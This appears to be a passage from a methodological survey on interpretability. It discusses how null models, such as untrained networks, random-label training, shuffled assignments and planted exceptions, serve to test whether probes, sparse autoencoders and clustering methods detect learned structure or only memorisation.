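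Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which would help a probe on both tasks.

Control tasks work differently for images than for text. The same word occurs in many sentences, so a probe that memorises a word's tag can also use it on held-out text. Photographs don't repeat, so a probe can match random image labels only on the images used to fit it. The number of images also matters, because by Cover's theorem a linear probe on 512 units can generally fit any two-way labelling of 500 images, so a perfect score on those images would be worthless as evidence.

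Several later papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. The paper's own probe reached 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its accuracy on the real one. Judged by selectivity, the gap between those two accuracies, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, because a control task requires the probe to recognise words, and some networks make words easier to recognise than others, so selectivity depends on the network as well as the probe.

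Selectivity also depends on how the researcher tunes the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a score that doesn't need such tuning. The score is the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations, so labels that a probe can only memorise take more bits than labels that follow a simple pattern.

### Memorising, untrained and ordinary networks side by side

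Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, compared three kinds of network: untrained, trained on partly or fully random labels, and trained on true labels. One experiment used InceptionV3, a convolutional network, and photographs of textures in 47 categories. Linear probes on an early layer had to predict simple properties of each photograph, such as the share of its pixels that were cyan. These are the mean squared errors on 376 images that the researchers hadn't used to fit the probes:

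| Property | Untrained | Random labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan | 200,000 | 0.032 | 0.070 |
| Orange | 700,000 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Texture: energy | 2,000,000 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Texture: correlation | 800,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Graziani and colleagues conclude that even fully memorising networks learn colour and texture in their early layers, and that this helps them memorise. The comparison between the two trained networks supports part of this conclusion. The errors are similar, so a network doesn't need meaningful labels for its early layers to make colour and texture easy to read.

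The comparison with the untrained network is much less convincing. A share of pixels lies between 0 and 1, so a probe that always guessed the same share would have an error of at most 1. An error of 200,000 means the regression failed on the untrained layer, perhaps because of how its activations were scaled. It doesn't show that the layer lacked colour information. A null model is useful only if the method runs properly on it, and comparing each probe with a constant guess is a simple way to check.

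Their experiment on handwritten digits is more informative because it tested a range of degrees of corruption. Probes predicted the area of each digit from the six hidden layers of a fully connected network. In the first layer, probe accuracy didn't depend on the degree of corruption. In later layers, accuracy fell as corruption rose, and it fell more in deeper layers. A steady trend like this is harder to explain as an accident of one network than a single difference between two extremes would be.

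### What each null model removes

A null model lacks the property that a method claims to detect, but it usually lacks other properties too. A difference in scores can come from any of them.

| Null model | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | Everything the network learned | Architecture and images |
| Random labels | The relation between images and labels | Training, fitted labels and regularities of the images |
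| Random pixels | Regularities of the images and their relation to the labels | Training and fitted labels |
| Shuffled cluster assignments | Any match between clusters and labels or classes | The network, the images and the cluster sizes |

If a result appears in the null model trained on random labels but not in the one trained on random pixels, it depends on regularities of the photographs. If it appears in both, it probably comes from the process of fitting labels. Yu and Guth found that memorising random pixels also speeds up later training, so this speed-up probably comes from fitting labels.

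Shuffled assignments take the least compute of any null model, but they are often too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) explains why for networks trained to solve physics equations. The concepts it looks for, such as how fast a quantity changes, vary smoothly across space and time. Shuffling a concept's values destroys this smoothness, so every concept scored more than five standard deviations above its shuffled version. But an untrained network also computes smooth functions, and can match a concept without learning anything about it.

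With photographs too, even an untrained layer can match the true classes better than chance, so scoring higher than the shuffle doesn't show that the network learned the match. The shuffle is a fair test for random labels, because the images carry no information about them.

*PhysSAE* therefore compares each network with five untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations. A result counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the null scores.

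Researchers can also design shuffles that preserve more. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from this reasoning will succeed when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The paper uses two controls:

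- All states at a position get the same random label, so a probe can learn these labels only by recognising the position.
- The real labels are shuffled among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other pattern.

All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Position alone therefore can't explain their success. A researcher studying clusters could run a similar control by shuffling true classes only among images with similar colours. If the clusters match the true classes better than the shuffled ones, those colours alone can't explain the match.

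Testing many layers and settings produces some false findings, no matter how good the null model is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this by running 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained version of the language model BERT. The paper tests many combinations of activations in each layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive, and some pass the usual 5% threshold. A standard correction for the number of tests would probably remove these weak correlations. Similarly, scoring clusters in 12 layers with five values of k gives 60 scores, and about three would pass the threshold by chance.

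### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, stands for one concept. To check this automatically, they have a language model describe the texts that activate a latent, then test whether the description can be used to identify the words that activate that latent.

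Heap and colleagues applied this test to the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. Besides the trained models, they tested versions with the models' starting weights and versions with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared.

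In many settings, trained and randomised models scored similarly, especially the larger models. Only the control with random input vectors scored near chance. The score therefore depends heavily on whether a word has the same input vector each time it occurs, and much less on what the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words, and this did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as they would if they represented more abstract concepts. In randomised models, latents tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual average scores can't show whether sparse autoencoders have found learned features, not that the autoencoders fail to find them.

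These networks had random weights instead of being trained on random labels, so they had memorised nothing. The result shows that a score can be almost unaffected by training. It doesn't show whether the method would misclassify memorisation as a general rule, which a random-label network would test.

One can also randomise the tool instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions whose dictionary or encoder stays at or near its random starting values. When the dictionary could move only slightly from its starting point, the autoencoder reconstructed activations about as well as a fully trained one, and sometimes better. The equivalent for k-means is to pick k activations at random as centres and assign every point to the nearest one, without updating the centres. If these groups match the classes as well as the finished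 clusters do, the clustering algorithm has added little.

### Baselines for clustering methods

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*, clustered activations from different parts of a single image, which divides the picture into regions. They measured how often one of five regions roughly matched an object that people had marked. A match required the overlap between the region's box and the object's box to exceed half of their combined area. These are the results, in per cent, on a standard set of photographs:

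| Source of the regions | Images with a match |
|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, untrained | 45.2 |
| Same architecture, trained on ImageNet | 68.7 |
| Same architecture, trained on STL-10, a much smaller image set | 44.2 |
| Same architecture, trained on chest X-rays | 42.8 |
| Algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position | 43.1 |

The 44.2% for STL-10 isn't evidence that the network had learned to recognise objects, because an untrained network does just as well, and so does an algorithm with no network. One reason these scores are so high is that the scoring selects the best region by comparing it with the marked objects, which raises every score. Only the network trained on ImageNet clearly exceeds the baseline, by 23.5 percentage points. Boubekki and colleagues also tested a larger transformer trained on ImageNet, which scored only 44.1%, so training on a large dataset doesn't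 guarantee an improvement on this measure.

Baselines that need no network are useful for language models too. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) clustered language models' activations on harmful and harmless requests. In the best layers of two models trained to follow instructions, 99% and 100% of the harmful requests fell into clusters with no harmless ones. Clustering the requests by word counts alone put 27% of the harmful requests in such clusters.

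Before instruction training, the best layer of one model, Gemma, reached 23%. Shuffling which requests counted as harmful reduced this almost to zero, so 23% is impressive compared with the shuffled result but not with the word-count baseline. The comparison with word counts is rough because Gemma's layer had 49 clusters and the baseline had 161, and smaller clusters are more likely to be pure. Rumbelow also found that separation in the instruction-trained models persisted at similar numbers of clusters.

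Another 2026 project used repeated k-means to divide activations from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into 2,048 clusters. A second language model had to tell 20 text snippets from one cluster apart from 20 snippets taken from different clusters. It succeeded about 97% of the time, compared with 79% for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The project's list of remaining tests includes randomly initialised models. Heap and colleagues' results make that test important, because a randomised model can also produce similar activations for repeated uses of the same word, and clusters built around single words would look coherent.

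### A test procedure

The following procedure would test whether a clustering method can distinguish learned categories from memorised labels:

1. Write down the claim before looking at any clusters, for example "the deep layers group images by categories that also apply to new images".
2. Choose a set of starting weights and save a copy as the untrained network.
3. From the same starting weights, train one network on true labels and another on random labels until both fit their training sets equally well.
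4. Cluster the same layers of all three networks, with the same images, number of clusters and preprocessing. Do this separately for training images and held-out images.
5. Score the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, against assigned labels for the training images and true classes for the held-out ones.
6. Repeat everything with new starting weights and new random labels, and record how much the scores vary.

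The number of controls limits how strong the conclusion can be. A network that is no different from its five controls will still get the highest of the six scores one time in six. With 19 controls, this falls to one in 20, the usual 5% threshold.

Here are invented average scores that vary by about 0.02 between repetitions:

| Clusters compared with | True-label network | Random-label network | Untrained network |
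|---|---|---|---|
| Deep layer, training images, assigned label | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.04 for true labels, 0.00 for random ones |
| Deep layer, held-out images, true class | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Early layer, held-out images, true class | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

In the first row, both trained networks score far above the untrained one, so training on the labels produced the groups. The score of 0.97 isn't evidence of meaningful categories, because the network trained on random labels scores 0.90. The small difference might only reflect how close each network is to neural collapse. A method that used this row to identify "learned categories" would also find them in the random-label network, and so would fail the test.

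The second row supports a stronger claim and provides the evidence required for the claim in step 1. The true-label network groups new images by class, while the untrained network hardly does so, so training created most of this grouping. The random-label network was also trained on photographs and fitted its labels, but its score is near zero. The grouping therefore depends on labels that are related to the images.

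The differences in the third row are close in size to the variation between repetitions, so they don't support any claim about learning. The early groups may still be real, but the untrained network has them too.

The random-label network scores 0.01 in the deep layer, but a probe might still find the true classes there.

### Differences in training

Randomising the labels removes the rule that links images to labels, but it also changes the network in other ways. Networks take longer to fit random labels, end up with smaller margins, and have inner weight matrices of higher rank. An interpretability method might respond to one of these differences and appear to have detected that the network learned no rule.

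The size of the weights is one possible cause. Heap and colleagues found that models given new random weights of the trained size scored more like the trained models than models with the original starting weights did. For clustering, rescaling every activation vector to the same length removes part of this problem. Training a second true-label network for as many epochs as the random-label network needed helps test whether training time also matters. If the method's score differs between the two true-label networks, the researcher has to allow for training time before attributing anything to the labels.

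Even after any of these adjustments, the networks differ in more than their labels. Longer training, larger weights and smaller margins may be part of how a network memorises, so removing them could remove what the experimenter wants to study.

### Why one extreme test isn't enough

A method can pass for trivial reasons. A saliency map made of fresh random noise would change completely between the two networks in the data randomisation test, so it would pass without explaining anything. A score that reported a network's accuracy on new images would also perfectly separate networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such false findings "a low bar". Failing is more informative than passing, but only for claims about labels, because a method meant to describe the architecture or the images should give similar results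 for both networks.

Fully random labels are also an unusual case, because real models mix general rules with memorised items. A method might recognise pure memorisation but miss it when it affects only a few examples. Researchers can create mixtures of rules and memorised items in known amounts.

One way is to train a series of networks with different corruption degrees. If the experimenter redraws a share c of the labels at random from K possible labels, the share that is still correct is

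1 − c + c/K

With ten labels, 55% of examples have the correct label at a corruption degree of 50%, 19% at 90% and 10% at 100%. Even at 90%, the correct label is about twice as common as each wrong one, so there is still a rule to learn. A score meant to measure learned categories should generally fall as corruption rises, though it needn't fall in a straight line, because networks can learn a rule well from noisy labels. If the score stays constant up to 90% and drops only at 100%, the method can detect fully random labels but can't distinguish between lower levels of corruption.

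An experimenter can also test a method by planting exceptions. Suppose they give wrong labels to 500 of 50,000 training images and keep a list. After training, a clustering method flags every image whose neighbours in a middle layer mostly have a different label from its own. If it flags 600 images and 400 of them are on the list, it has found 80% of the planted exceptions. The other 200 aren't necessarily mistakes, since ordinary datasets also contain mislabelled and unusual images that a network has to memorise. Training another network without the planted exceptions would show whether the method flags those 200 images again.

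Random labels and planted exceptions test whether a method recognises memorisation, while a planted rule tests whether it can find learned structure. Kroeger and Bindschaedler planted a rule by adding coloured patches to pictures of cats and dogs. Of 10,000 images, their method placed 4,578 in a group of almost entirely dogs with blue patches and 4,572 in a group of almost entirely cats with red patches. A third group of 847 images had patches of mixed colours and contained 416 cats and 431 dogs. The method therefore found the planted rule and separated out many of the images to which it didn't apply.

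Planted cases still differ from much of what real models memorise. A randomly mislabelled cat contradicts a rule the network has learned from thousands of other cats, whereas a telephone number or the name of a capital city usually doesn't conflict with any such rule. A method that finds mislabelled images by their unusual neighbours could therefore miss memorised facts like these, so researchers would need to plant them separately.
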